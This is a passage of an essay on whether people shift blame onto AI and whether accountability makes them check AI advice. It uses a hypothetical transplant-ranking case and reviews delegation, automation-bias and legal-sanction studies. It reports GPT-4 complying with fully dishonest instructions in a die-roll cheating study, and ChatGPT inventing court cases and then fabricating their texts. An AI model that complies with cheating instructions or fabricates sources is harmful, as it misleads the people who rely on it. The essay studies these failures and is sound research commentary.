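Not everyone accepts that such gaps exist. *In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference paper, describes the dispute using the example of a hospital patient who dies because AI software wrongly gave them low priority. Köhler and colleagues argue that the familiar standards of negligence and recklessness already cover the vast majority of these cases. A person who knows that she can't predict what a machine will do can be reckless in relying on it. List agrees that unpredictability alone doesn't excuse manufacturers and operators, although he thinks some gaps remain possible. Others insist that the gaps are real and common,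 because nobody can predict the outputs of learning machines even in principle.

A definition by Johannes Himmelreich, which List adopts, helps to show how much of this disagreement is about particular cases. There is a responsibility gap when something that acts in only a minimal sense does something, nobody else is fully responsible for it, and a normal human being who did the same thing *would* have been responsible. With this in mind, there are several ways in which the software might have put Daniel second:

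- The hospital knew that the software sometimes behaved erratically and used it without any testing. The hospital was reckless, so there is no gap.
- Everyone took reasonable care, but the software's estimate of Daniel's survival was mistaken. A careful human expert who made the same honest mistake wouldn't deserve blame, so this is a misfortune and there is no gap here either.
- Everyone took reasonable care, but the software had learned to mark down patients from poor districts in a way that no available test could reveal. A person who marked patients down for living in a poor district would deserve blame. Here nobody does, and there is a gap.

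Real gaps therefore seem possible but rarer than Matthias suggested. They may also shrink as people learn more. Once hospitals know that software can pick up this kind of bias, and once there are tests for it, a hospital that doesn't run them is negligent.

According to *In the loop, out of sync*, even the firmest believers in gaps accept that they depend on the context, and that people can prevent them by keeping meaningful control. On one proposal, by Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, a system has to respond to the reasons that the relevant people would consider decisive, and at least one person involved has to understand its abilities, its limits and its likely effects. An ethics committee could probably arrange for this. (Danaher, who welcomes some gaps, would not want people to close every one.)

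Blame is harder to assign when people's judgment has eroded. Suppose the members have relied on the software for so long that they no longer notice unfairness of the kind Daniel suffered. Babushkina thinks they may be to blame for letting their understanding decline, much as people can be to blame for bad habits. That seems fair in the case of a member who used to argue about such cases and gradually stopped bothering, but it is harder to justify for a newcomer who has never seen such an argument.

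Even without a responsibility gap, someone other than the committee may be responsible. List's roles apply to AI systems as well as to companies. The committee used the ranking, the hospital's managers authorised the software, and the supplier designed it. If the supplier concealed that the survival estimate took distance into account, most of the blame belongs to the supplier. The committee members would then have learned that trusting the software excused them, which is the opposite of what Yang expects them to learn.

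On the other hand, the committee could still be responsible even if the machine were too. Constantinescu and colleagues cite Michael Zimmerman's remark that responsibility is not to be cut up like a pie. If two people plan a robbery together, each can be fully to blame. They even think good advice can increase a person's responsibility, because someone who understands a decision better deserves more blame for getting it wrong and more credit for getting it right. Likewise, if one of List's future machines gave the committee a biased recommendation, the machine might deserve blame for the bias while the members still deserved blame for signing within two minutes.

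The members can be responsible whether or not the software is, so the accountability argument depends less on what machines are than Yang supposes.

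## Whether people shift blame onto machines anyway

People's beliefs about machines matter more. The chair told Daniel's family that "the algorithm put Daniel second." If the chair half believed that this settled who was to blame, the chair would have less reason to think hard about the next case, even if that belief was mistaken.

Psychologists and economists have tested whether people shift blame onto machines by studying how people behave and feel when a machine is involved in their decisions, and how onlookers judge them.

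### Letting a machine act for them

Tontrup and Sprigman, in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, gave people $10 to divide between themselves and a stranger. These allocators could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by telling the recipient a payment code, though this made the experiment take much longer. About 35% chose to involve ChatGPT, and they gave away significantly less money than the others. In a control condition, an ordinary computer program replaced ChatGPT, to separate the effect of the AI's apparent responsibility from the effect of using any intermediary.

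Allocators chose whether to involve the AI. Those with a generous disposition were more likely to involve it, and so were those who thought the AI bore more of the responsibility. This fits Tontrup and Sprigman's interpretation that the AI made people more comfortable being less generous. It is also close to a pure case of shifting blame, because there was little judgment for the AI to take over.

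The effect doesn't appear everywhere. RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* describes experiments in which delegating to an AI made people more generous in the same kind of game, but less cooperative in three others. Participants mostly treated delegation as a way to earn money, and delegated again when it had been profitable.

The largest body of evidence concerns cheating. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied it with a die-roll game in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants watched ten rolls in private and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they earned the most by always reporting a six, whatever they rolled. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine report for them and instructed it in different ways.

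| How participants reported the rolls | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| By themselves | 95% |
| By giving the machine a rule for each number on the die | About 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 12–16% |

This study had 597 participants. A second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, produced nearly the same figures.

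When people cheat through a machine, the vagueness of the instruction seems to matter more than the chance to blame the machine, because someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to write down a lie. When Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a machine, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no evidence that people asked the machine to cheat more than the human. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary of the research, reports only "some evidence" of such a difference once a tax-evasion game is included.

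The difference was much clearer in whether the agents complied. Given fully dishonest instructions in the die-roll game, GPT-4 complied 93% of the time and human agents only 42%, even though the humans could earn a bonus by complying. Delegating to a machine therefore removes the chance that a human agent will refuse.

This applies more to the hospital's managers than to its ethics committee. Managers can tell the software to "get the most years of life out of this month's organs" without writing that it should pass over people who live far from a clinic. But Köbis and colleagues measured cheating rather than guilt, and they found that people didn't seek out the excuse. The researchers had expected more people to delegate when the instructions could be vague, but about half delegated whatever the method.

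### Feeling less responsible

In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) removed the selfish motive. Their participants chose between giving $5 for a mosquito net, which would protect one child from malaria, and $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. The researchers paid out one in ten of the donations, except in a version they described as hypothetical. Participants could also pass the choice on, some to another participant and others to an AI, and never learn the outcome.

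Most people made the decision themselves. In an initial study of 800 people, mostly students, 17% delegated when they could use an AI, compared with 7% when they could use a person. In a much larger study of Germans and Americans, the figures were 28% and 18%. The gap was widest when the donation was real, because real stakes made people more willing to delegate to an AI and less willing to delegate to another person.

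People who had delegated felt less responsible by about three-quarters of a point on a five-point scale, and by a further quarter of a point if they had delegated to an AI. Hüholt and Szech can't tell whether delegating made people feel less responsible or whether people who already felt less responsible were more willing to delegate.

In the initial study, 44% of those who delegated to a person said they wanted to hand over responsibility, but only 19% of those who delegated to an AI said so. Those who chose the AI more often said that it would make a better decision, although they knew nothing about how it worked. In the larger study, people also rated AI's moral abilities slightly higher (2.81 against 2.63 on a five-point scale) when they faced a real choice and could pass it to an AI. Hüholt and Szech suspect that people talk themselves into trusting the machine because this gives them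 a respectable reason to avoid the choice. That is plausible, though the difference in ratings was small. A committee member who says that the software is better at ranking patients may not know whether they are assessing the software or dreading the discussion.

Faas and colleagues, in *Don't blame me*, tested overseers instead of delegators. Their 274 participants watched ten videos from a simulated delivery drone. Whenever the drone got into trouble, the screen showed six actions, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. For some participants, an AI had greyed out all but four, two or one of the actions. In the last video, the drone crashed whatever they did.

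Participants with a single option felt less responsible than everyone else. They also felt they had known less and had done less to cause the crash. Those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. So the AI's help didn't weaken participants' sense of responsibility as long as they had a choice to make.

People with one option are arguably right to feel less responsible, because they barely have the control that responsibility requires. It is also unclear whether they thought the responsibility had moved to the machine. According to the paper's abstract, participants' views of the AI's responsibility didn't change with the number of options, but according to its results section, they differed between the group with one option and the group with six. The drone also put nobody in danger. Still, the result is encouraging for an ethics committee, which can choose either patient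 and has time to think.

### Easier on oneself than on others

*Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias* (Dong and Bocian, 2023) provides the most direct comparison between how people judge themselves and how they judge others. Across three studies, 1,259 Americans read short stories involving a person and an AI. In one story, the owner of a self-driving car picks its "Assertive" setting and the car hits a pedestrian. Participants who imagined being the owner blamed themselves a little less than other participants blamed an owner called Alex, and they rated the car as more able to think and perceive.

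Another story is closer to the committee's situation. In it, either the participant or someone called Riley consults an AI adviser about how to split $10, then keeps $8. If the adviser had called this split ethical, participants judged themselves more leniently than they judged Riley (−11.6 against −20.8, on a scale from −50 to 50). If it had called the split unethical, they judged themselves more harshly than they judged Riley (−18.2 against −12.9). An AI's approval therefore seems to ease people's consciences, and its disapproval may trouble them. But no version had a neutral AI, so it is hard to say whether the approval or the disapproval made the difference.

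These participants only imagined acting badly, and Dong and Bocian didn't compare the AI with a human adviser. People may excuse themselves just as readily when a colleague is involved. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, made a comparison of this kind. Their participants imagined a two-member team at a bank that had processed loans in a discriminatory way, with nothing to indicate which member had caused the problem. The other member of the team was either an AI or a human. These are the average responsibility ratings, out of 100, from the last of four studies, which had 601 participants:

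| Whose responsibility | Teamed with a human | Teamed with an AI |
|---|---|---|
| One's own | 45 | 56 |
| Another employee's | 55 | 64 |

People held the human more responsible when the teammate was an AI, even when they were that human themselves. The other three studies found the same. Nyilasy and colleagues think this is because people see an AI at work as bound by its instructions, so the human seems to be the one with discretion.

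People also judged themselves more leniently than they judged another employee, by eight to ten points, but the gap was no wider with an AI teammate than with a human one. It may therefore reflect people's usual leniency toward themselves rather than an effect of working with AI.

These ratings are hard to reconcile with the donation study. Nyilasy and colleagues didn't preregister their studies, and their participants rated an imaginary mistake. Perhaps the important difference is that the bank employees hadn't chosen to hand anything over. People who are simply assigned an AI teammate may take more responsibility, while people who want to be rid of a decision find that an AI makes this easier, and a committee could include both.

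But people can feel responsible for a decision without having done the thinking themselves. In interviews for *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), people who had read an AI's reasoning about a moral decision said it steered them to the "correct" answer, yet they still felt that the decision was theirs. One admitted to "something of a hint" but insisted, "I was making this decision entirely on my own." This person didn't shift any blame but may still have handed over some judgment without noticing.

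### How onlookers judge the person

Onlookers mostly treat AI advice like human advice. For *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra recruited 633 evaluators, representative of the US population, and let them fine people who had made a real choice. Those people could keep 100 points, or keep 60 and give 40 to a charity. Some had first read advice, written by a human or by GPT-4, to be selfish or to share. Evaluators knew what the advice recommended but didn't read it. They could spend up to 20 of their own points on a fine, and each point spent took three from the person fined.

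On average, they spent 5.4 points punishing someone who had been selfish without any advice, 4.3 points if the person had followed advice to be selfish, and about 6 points if the person had ignored advice to share. Whether the advice came from a human or an AI made no significant difference in either case.

Bad advice reduced the punishment for selfish people by about a fifth, and advice from an AI reduced it no more than advice from a human. Evaluators held people slightly more responsible after AI advice than after human advice, but they didn't pay to punish them more. That may be because the difference in responsibility was so small, or because evaluators divided responsibility between the person and the adviser but could fine only the person.

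One smaller result is relevant to the worry that accountable people might find it safer to follow the software. Evaluators spent slightly more on punishing *generous* people who had ignored selfish advice (2.2 points) than generous people who had received no advice (1.9). If onlookers dislike seeing people reject advice even when they do the right thing, a committee that overrules the software's ranking risks their disapproval.

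*The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022) reports a similar result. In scenarios about courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare, people held a biased decision-maker less responsible if an AI had contributed, but the reduction was about the same as when a human adviser had contributed.

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, found that delegating a decision reduced blame only when the delegate was a machine. They write that decision-makers can rid themselves of guilt more easily by delegating to machines than to people, but they measured how others treated the delegators, not what the delegators felt. In their experiment, 149 participants at a German university solved logic puzzles that determined another person's pay. Each could let their own answers count or delegate, some to another participant and others to an algorithm exactly as accurate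 as the people in the room. The person whose pay was at stake could then raise or lower the decision-maker's earnings by up to €4.

After a failure, people gave an average bonus of €0.85 to someone who had relied on their own work and €1.30 to someone who had delegated to the machine. When the delegate was human, the bonuses were €0.73 and €0.83, which is not a significant difference.

This is weak evidence that machines make better scapegoats. The result for machines only just reached significance (p = 0.041), and Feier and colleagues didn't test directly whether it differed from the result for humans. The task was also a puzzle with a right answer, so delegating it might seem sensible rather than evasive. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) looked at decisions about dividing money fairly, and found that people considered an unfair offer less appropriate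 when a language model made it on someone's behalf than when a human made it.

### Blaming the machine as well

People do blame machines. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, ran two surveys of 200 people each, using real bail cases from Florida. An AI or a human advised on bail in one survey and decided it in the other. Participants blamed the AI about as much as the human for the same task, and expected both to justify their decisions. But they were more inclined to say that a human had a duty to protect the defendant's rights.

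Knowing that a machine is a tool doesn't seem to stop people from blaming it. Dolan (2023), in *Held responsible, yet mere tools*, reports on a study in which people held AI driving assistants responsible while still regarding them mainly as tools. Bryson's advice to describe machines as tools may therefore not be enough to keep blame on people. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* (2024) describes research by Minjoo Joo, who found that people blamed AI systems more when they saw them as having humanlike minds. People might therefore shift blame more readily onto a chatty assistant than onto a ranked list of patients.

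But people can blame a machine without excusing the person. Lima and colleagues asked about each agent separately, so their participants could have blamed the software without blaming the judge any less. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra instead made evaluators divide responsibility, and the evaluators assigned nearly two-thirds to the person even when that person had followed selfish AI advice.

### Whether anyone is asking

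The evidence suggests that people who pass a decision to a machine tend to feel less responsible for it, while onlookers still hold them mainly responsible. Neither pattern always holds, since the imaginary bank employees took more responsibility on themselves and onlookers make some allowance for bad advice. But the findings still raise a problem for Yang's argument, because some people feel that they have handed responsibility to a machine and act on that feeling.

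The split weakens people's sense that a decision is theirs more than it weakens their reason to expect questions about it. Daniel's family will still blame the committee, but their anger can improve the decision only if the members expect it when they vote. Members who feel that the software shares the blame may think they won't have to explain much.

Yang could reply that most of these experiments leave out accountability. Nobody could check what the die had shown. The researchers asked the donors and the drone's overseers for their reasons, but only to collect data, so there was no forum in Bovens's sense to judge the answers. People cheat more through a machine when no one can catch them, but we can infer little from that about a committee that has to face a grieving family.

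This is a good reply, and the experiment by Feier and colleagues gives it slight support. Participants knew that the person they affected would judge them. Of those who could delegate to the machine, 56% did so, compared with 46% of those who could delegate to a human, and the difference was not significant. However, the sample was small enough that it could easily have missed a real difference of ten points. Participants also faced only a bonus or a fine, and never had to explain themselves.

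The reply also narrows the argument considerably. If the protection depends on the forum, a machine's inability to bear responsibility protects judgment only where people have to answer for their decisions, as they may on an ethics committee. But a person who asks a chatbot whether she owes her sister an apology is much more like the participants in the donation study, because nobody is likely to judge how she decided.

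## Whether accountable people check AI advice more

Yang expects ethics committee members to look harder at the software's ranking if they know that a review panel will question them about Ruth and Daniel. Psychologists studied how accountability affects people's thinking long before chatbots could give advice, and their results support Yang's expectation only under certain conditions.

### How people prepare for questions

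Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on when accountability reduces people's biases, when it makes no difference and when it makes them worse, and found examples of each. They use "accountability" roughly as Bovens does, although the forum in a typical experiment was just a researcher asking questions.

*Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) summarises encouraging early results from several experiments that Philip Tetlock ran in the 1980s. People who expected to justify their judgments gave less weight to whatever they had heard first. They were also less inclined to explain someone's behaviour by character alone. Both tendencies would help a committee that sees the ranking before it sees anything else.

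But people can prepare for questions without thinking harder. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, found that people who know their audience's view and haven't yet committed themselves tend to move towards that view, which takes little effort. People who don't know the audience's view are more likely to consider several sides of the question. Once people have committed themselves, they put most of their effort into defending their position.

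In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock described the useful kind of preparation as "preemptive self-criticism", in which people try to anticipate a reasonable person's objections. He contrasted it with "post-decisional bolstering", in which they stick to their decision and become defensive.

The members have most reason to ask what the ranking left out if they expect a review from the start and can't guess what the reviewers think. If the hospital's director has praised the software in public and will chair the review, the members know what the director wants to hear, and the easiest way to prepare is to follow the ranking. If they learn about the review a week after signing the ranking, they will probably look for reasons why Ruth was the right choice.

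Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability is most likely to make people think self-critically if they learn about it before they form an opinion, and if their audience:

- has views that they don't know;
- cares about accuracy;
- cares more about how they decided than about any particular result;
- knows the subject reasonably well;
- has a legitimate reason for asking.

Daniel's family has an excellent reason for asking, and the result they wanted is obvious. But Ruth has a family too, and the members can't please both, so before the vote they can't prepare simply by agreeing with the people who will question them.

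Most of this evidence comes from laboratories, but Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, studied working professionals by staging a simulated meeting with staff from several advertising agencies. Accountability led the account managers to give more weight to market research and the creative staff to give it less. It also made people more confident, whether or not they were right. Brown concludes that accountable people sometimes favour information acceptable to the colleagues they feel they answer to, even when it isn't the most accurate. A surgeon and a chaplain on the same ethics committee may feel they answer to quite different colleagues.

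### Students and pilots with automated aids

Automation bias leads people to miss problems that a machine didn't flag and to follow its mistaken advice. In *Automation*, Skitka measured both errors in 80 students who did tasks like an airline pilot's, such as watching gauges and keeping a moving target centred. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do.

The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of these six, while students without it missed 0.18. Six other times, the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments. Students followed the aid in 3.92 of these cases on average, even though the researchers had told them the instruments were always right.

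Excessive trust doesn't fully explain this, because the students thought the aid was right about 82% of the time, when it was actually right 94% of the time. The aid still helped overall. Students who used it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those who didn't.

In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported that some forms of accountability reduced these errors. Students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, checked the aid's recommendations more and made fewer errors of both kinds. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) had already reported benefits in two groups of people.

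This is probably the best direct evidence for Yang's prediction. Nobody could shift the blame onto the aid, and the students who expected to be questioned did more of their own checking. But they only had to glance at a gauge that was always right, and they knew where to look. A committee member has no such gauge for checking whether the ranking is fair to Daniel.

The results were less clear for professionals. In *Automation bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots who flew aircraft with computerised cockpits. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors.

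Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt more accountable checked more, but they found this only when they looked back through the results. It doesn't establish that feeling accountable made pilots check, because careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. The pilots also already answered to airlines, regulators and passengers, so a researcher's questions may have added very little. If so, the experiment shows only that *extra* accountability did little, and not how the same pilots would behave without any.

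When explaining their decisions, the pilots also tended to remember warning signs that had never appeared. A review panel that asks committee members how they reached a decision could likewise get a sincere but wrong answer.

Wilkins tested whether accountability works without an authority figure in the room. He had 40 people play a computer game alongside an automated partner, and told half of them to expect an interview afterwards. The two groups differed in how many resources they shared and in the scores they and the partner achieved. They didn't differ significantly on the other eight measures, including how ready they felt to justify their decisions. Wilkins calls the results inconclusive. He also points out that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last, which matters to a committee that will use its software for years.

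### Reminding people that they are responsible

*Check the box!* (Kupfer and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment closest to the committee's situation. In it, 93 people, mostly psychology students, played recruiters. For each of two jobs, a dashboard rated ten applicants and participants chose five. The researchers planted three errors in each set of ratings. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification, and underrated one because it didn't recognise an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening the pages behind the ratings.

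Everyone read the same basic instructions. One group also read that they had to check the ratings before deciding because similar systems make mistakes. Another read that European data protection law required them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the selection, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

| | Basic instructions | Warning about errors | Reminder of responsibility |
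|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they had checked because they felt responsible (1–5) | 2.6 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, first job | 4.1 | 4.4 | 4.2 |

The warning nearly doubled the number of detailed pages people opened for the first job. It also led them to spend longer reading the applicants' interviews with a chatbot for the second. The reminder of responsibility had no significant effect on checking, although people who read it were more likely to say they had checked because they felt responsible.

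This counts against Yang, but not decisively. People who read the reminder opened 2.15 more detailed pages than people with basic instructions (95% confidence interval −3.90 to 8.20), so the reminder's effect could be as large as the warning's. Neither message significantly improved people's choices, perhaps because most participants already chose at least four of the five suitable applicants. Participants who checked more did tend to choose better.

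Kupfer and colleagues suggest that volunteers in an experiment already expect someone to evaluate them, so a reminder adds little. They also cite research in which people performed better when held accountable for how they decided, but not when held accountable for the result. This second explanation fits their experiment poorly, because the reminder told people to expect questions about their reasoning.

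Older evidence also suggests that such warnings help. In another flight simulation by Skitka's group, people taught about automation bias did better than people who were only prompted to verify. Other researchers found that people who saw a system make mistakes during training checked it more later. So seeing a few rankings that went wrong may help the committee more than hearing again that the decision is theirs.

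### When the machine's answer is easier to defend

Accountability could even make people rely on a machine more. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023) asked people to imagine owning a house and estimate its value. Some were deciding whether to sell it, and others were reporting its value on a business loan application, where they could expect more scrutiny. Everyone made a first estimate, received advice from either an algorithm or a human estate agent, and then gave a final estimate.

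The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who starts at $300,000, receives advice of $340,000 and settles on $320,000 has moved halfway, so the weight is 0.5.

When participants knew nothing about the adviser's accuracy, those applying for a loan relied on the algorithm more than those deciding whether to sell. Aghazadeh and colleagues think that people who expect scrutiny want to look objective, and that using an algorithm's figure helps them do so. In a follow-up experiment, people whose goal was to be objective did prefer the algorithm over the human more strongly than people whose goal was to be accurate did.

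The ethics committee could reason in the same way. Its members could easily tell a review panel, "We followed the same ranking that we use for everyone," but if they said, "We thought Daniel's distance from the clinic shouldn't count," the panel would be more likely to question them further.

Accountability didn't make participants uncritical, however. In some versions of the experiment, people learned that the adviser was highly but not perfectly accurate. This increased reliance on the human adviser in both settings, but it increased reliance on the algorithm only among people deciding whether to sell. This suggests that people applying for a loan were thinking about the algorithm's mistakes. The two settings also differ in other ways. For example, loan applicants may simply want a high valuation. People can also rely more on an algorithm after thinking carefully about it, so a high weight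 of advice doesn't prove that they handed over their judgment.

Experiments with recent AI have more often varied the stakes than accountability itself. In *Bias in the Loop* (2026), 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had extracted from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. A bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference. People who had to type in the correct figure whenever they flagged an error made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. People who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors.

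A little extra typing affected people's behaviour more than the prospect of a bonus. This counts against arguments that rely on incentives, although a bonus differs from accountability because nobody has to explain anything to earn it. A hospital that asks for a written justification only when the committee departs from the ranking similarly makes disagreement more work.

### Lawyers and invented cases

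Court filings are a harder test, because if accountability reliably made people check what a machine wrote, we would expect to see it there. Lawyers answer personally for every document they sign, judges can fine them, and opposing lawyers have good reason to look for mistakes. Checking whether a cited case exists usually takes a few minutes.

In June 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they cited at least six cases that ChatGPT had invented. The case became famous, and many more followed. Damien Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* records decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, along with a few where AI use was unconfirmed. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) puts the total at 2,334 in late November 2026. These decisions come from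 dozens of countries, and many involve people who represented themselves.

In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), a US federal appeals court, wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating". New cases have since become less frequent. According to Robert, Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and had found 117 in the fourth by 23 November. At that pace the fourth quarter would end with about 200, though he may still find more.

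Charlotin credits the decline largely to better AI tools. If he is right, the decline is weak evidence that accountability makes lawyers check more, because they could be checking as rarely as before while the tools invent fewer cases. But penalties also became heavier. The UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a case in which a lawyer had to pay more than $55,000 in the other side's legal fees and the court recommended that the state bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise. Fear of such penalties may have made some lawyers more careful, but we can't separate the two explanations using the quarterly totals.

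### A suspension in Ohio

On 24 November 2026, the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer (Court News Ohio, *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations*, 2026). In 2025 she had filed a brief against the city of Cleveland that cited four cases that didn't exist. The city pointed this out about two weeks later, and the federal court told her to produce the cases or explain why she couldn't.

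She sent the court 1,395 pages of case law, which didn't include the four cases. At a hearing she offered three other cases, whose courts, dates or names didn't match. She didn't confirm that she had used AI to draft the brief, or acknowledge that she couldn't find the cases, until the judge questioned her. The court ordered her to pay $7,500. The later suspension also punished serious misconduct towards other clients, and by then she owed more than $647,000 in court judgments, so it doesn't show what penalty a lawyer would face for invented citations alone.

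This looks like an extreme case of the defensiveness that Tetlock described. The court gave her months to reconsider, but she had already signed the brief and used the time to defend it. Similarly, when the court in *Mata v. Avianca* asked for the missing opinions, the lawyers submitted copies that ChatGPT had also made up.

Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that in a Delaware case from the same month, a federal magistrate judge found three lawyers at fault for a brief with AI-generated authorities but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. It seems fair to treat an honest lawyer leniently, but he accepted the blame without having done the checking, like the committee that signed in two minutes.

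### Why lawyers didn't check

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn analysed 114 American cases involving lawyers, using Charlotin's data up to October 2025. About 90% of the firms had no more than 25 lawyers, and half were solo practices. Small practices dominate the American legal profession, so this doesn't prove their lawyers are more careless. But Pfefferkorn thinks heavy caseloads and a lack of support make it hard for them to check everything they sign.

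In many of these cases, the lawyers hadn't understood that AI tools could give false results. This fits Kupfer and colleagues' finding that a warning about errors prompted more checking. A lawyer who thinks ChatGPT works like a search engine can take her duties seriously and still see no reason to look up each case. But that excuse gets weaker as more fines are publicised, and one lawyer in Pfefferkorn's sample faced accusations in four cases within 30 days.

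People without lawyers accounted for another 160 American cases in the same data. They usually risk less, and Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) found that New York judges weren't imposing large fines on them. These cases don't establish that they made more mistakes because they had less to answer for, which would support Yang's argument. They also have less training and less access to legal databases, and nobody knows how many of them used AI without trouble.

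The figures for lawyers have the same problem. Charlotin can count only the filings in which a court noticed invented material, not those in which a lawyer caught it first. If ten times as many lawyers used AI in 2026 as in 2023, the number of cases could rise steeply even if each lawyer became more careful. Charlotin doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. The cases show that some lawyers fail to check AI output even when they are personally accountable for it, but we can't tell from them how much more lawyers check because they are accountable.

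Scientific papers give a better idea of scale. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that AI had invented 146,932 of the references from 2025. Authors put their names on these papers too. The invented references were more common among small teams and early-career researchers, and moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. A scientist who doesn't check a reference may reasonably expect that nobody else will, whereas a lawyer faces an opponent who benefits from finding the mistake.

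A lawyer who cites an invented case has failed to check a fact, and she may still have thought hard about what her client deserved. People may also find moral questions more engaging than citations. But citations are much easier to check than moral advice, because there is a definite answer to whether a case exists, and an opponent will often look it up. If some accountable people skip even this check, Yang needs a reason to expect better of them when checking takes a two-hour argument with no agreed answer.

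### What people answer for, and to whom

Much of the older research favours process accountability, in which people answer for how they decided, over outcome accountability, in which they answer for how things turned out. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews the benefits of process accountability but also notes blind spots in the research. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), which followed people making forecasts over many months, complicates the picture. Those who answered for accuracy did better than those who answered for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. But people who answered for their reasoning shared knowledge more effectively, which helped others forecast better. Answering for both produced more accurate forecasts than answering for reasoning alone.

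Forecasters eventually find out whether they were right. A hospital could also use outcome accountability for its software's survival estimates, by comparing them with how long patients lived. But judging the committee by Daniel's death would mostly punish bad luck. The members can really only answer for how they made the moral part of the decision.

The evidence that accountability makes people check AI advice more is strongest when they know in advance that they will be held accountable for the accuracy or overall quality of their decisions, by an informed audience whose preferred answer they can't guess. Accountability probably works better if they also know what mistakes the AI tends to make. There is much less evidence that reminding people of their legal responsibility adds anything. If the audience is likely to favour the AI's answer, accountability may push people towards it.

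Even the favourable experiments mostly measured whether people caught factual errors. The committee could verify every number in Daniel's file, including his distance from the clinic, and still not ask whether that distance should count against him. None of the experiments tested whether accountability makes people more likely to ask that kind of question.

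## Whether the incentive lasts as AI improves

Accountability may make people check an AI system's advice today but no longer do so as the AI improves. The students in Skitka's flight simulation had good reason to check their gauges because the aid made several mistakes. If it had made one mistake in 10,000 events, they would have been just as accountable, but checking would almost never have changed what they did.

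Yang claims that people responsible for a decision have a strong incentive to engage with advice. This holds only if the protection they get from thinking is worth the effort, and thinking protects them only if it makes a bad result or a bad explanation less likely. Two simple models show how this trade-off changes as the machine gets better.

### When independent judgment pays

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a person who sees an AI's answer and then either accepts it or works the problem out alone. She receives a reward γ if the final answer is right and pays a penalty β if it is wrong. Working alone also costs her an effort λ, whether or not she gets it right. P_AI is the chance that the AI is right, and P_H is the chance that she is right if she works alone. On average, her two options are worth:

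- accepting: P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β
- working alone: P_H × γ − (1 − P_H) × β − λ

She accepts if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Adding β to both sides and dividing by γ + β gives the rule:

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

The last term is the allowance she makes for effort. Suppose the reward is 1, the effort counts as a loss of 0.5 and she is right 80% of the time. With a penalty of 9, the allowance is 0.5/10, or 0.05, so she accepts the answer of any AI that is right at least 75% of the time, even if she would do better herself. With a penalty of 99, the allowance shrinks to 0.005, and the AI must be right at least 79.5% of the time. So far this supports Yang, because she gives in to laziness less when the penalty is larger.

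But a penalty can never push the threshold above 80%, her own accuracy. If the AI is right 95% of the time, no penalty makes it worthwhile for her to work alone. Heavier penalties give her more reason to accept the AI's answer, which beats working alone by 2 points when the penalty is 9 and by 15.5 points when it is 99. Whether she would be right to accept it is a separate question.

In the model, the decision-maker can't both consider the AI's answer and think for herself, so it leaves out heeding. The model also applies only to decisions with an agreed right answer, which the choice between Ruth and Daniel lacks. The committee's members could still trust the ranking because they are confident in the software's survival predictions.

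### When checking pays

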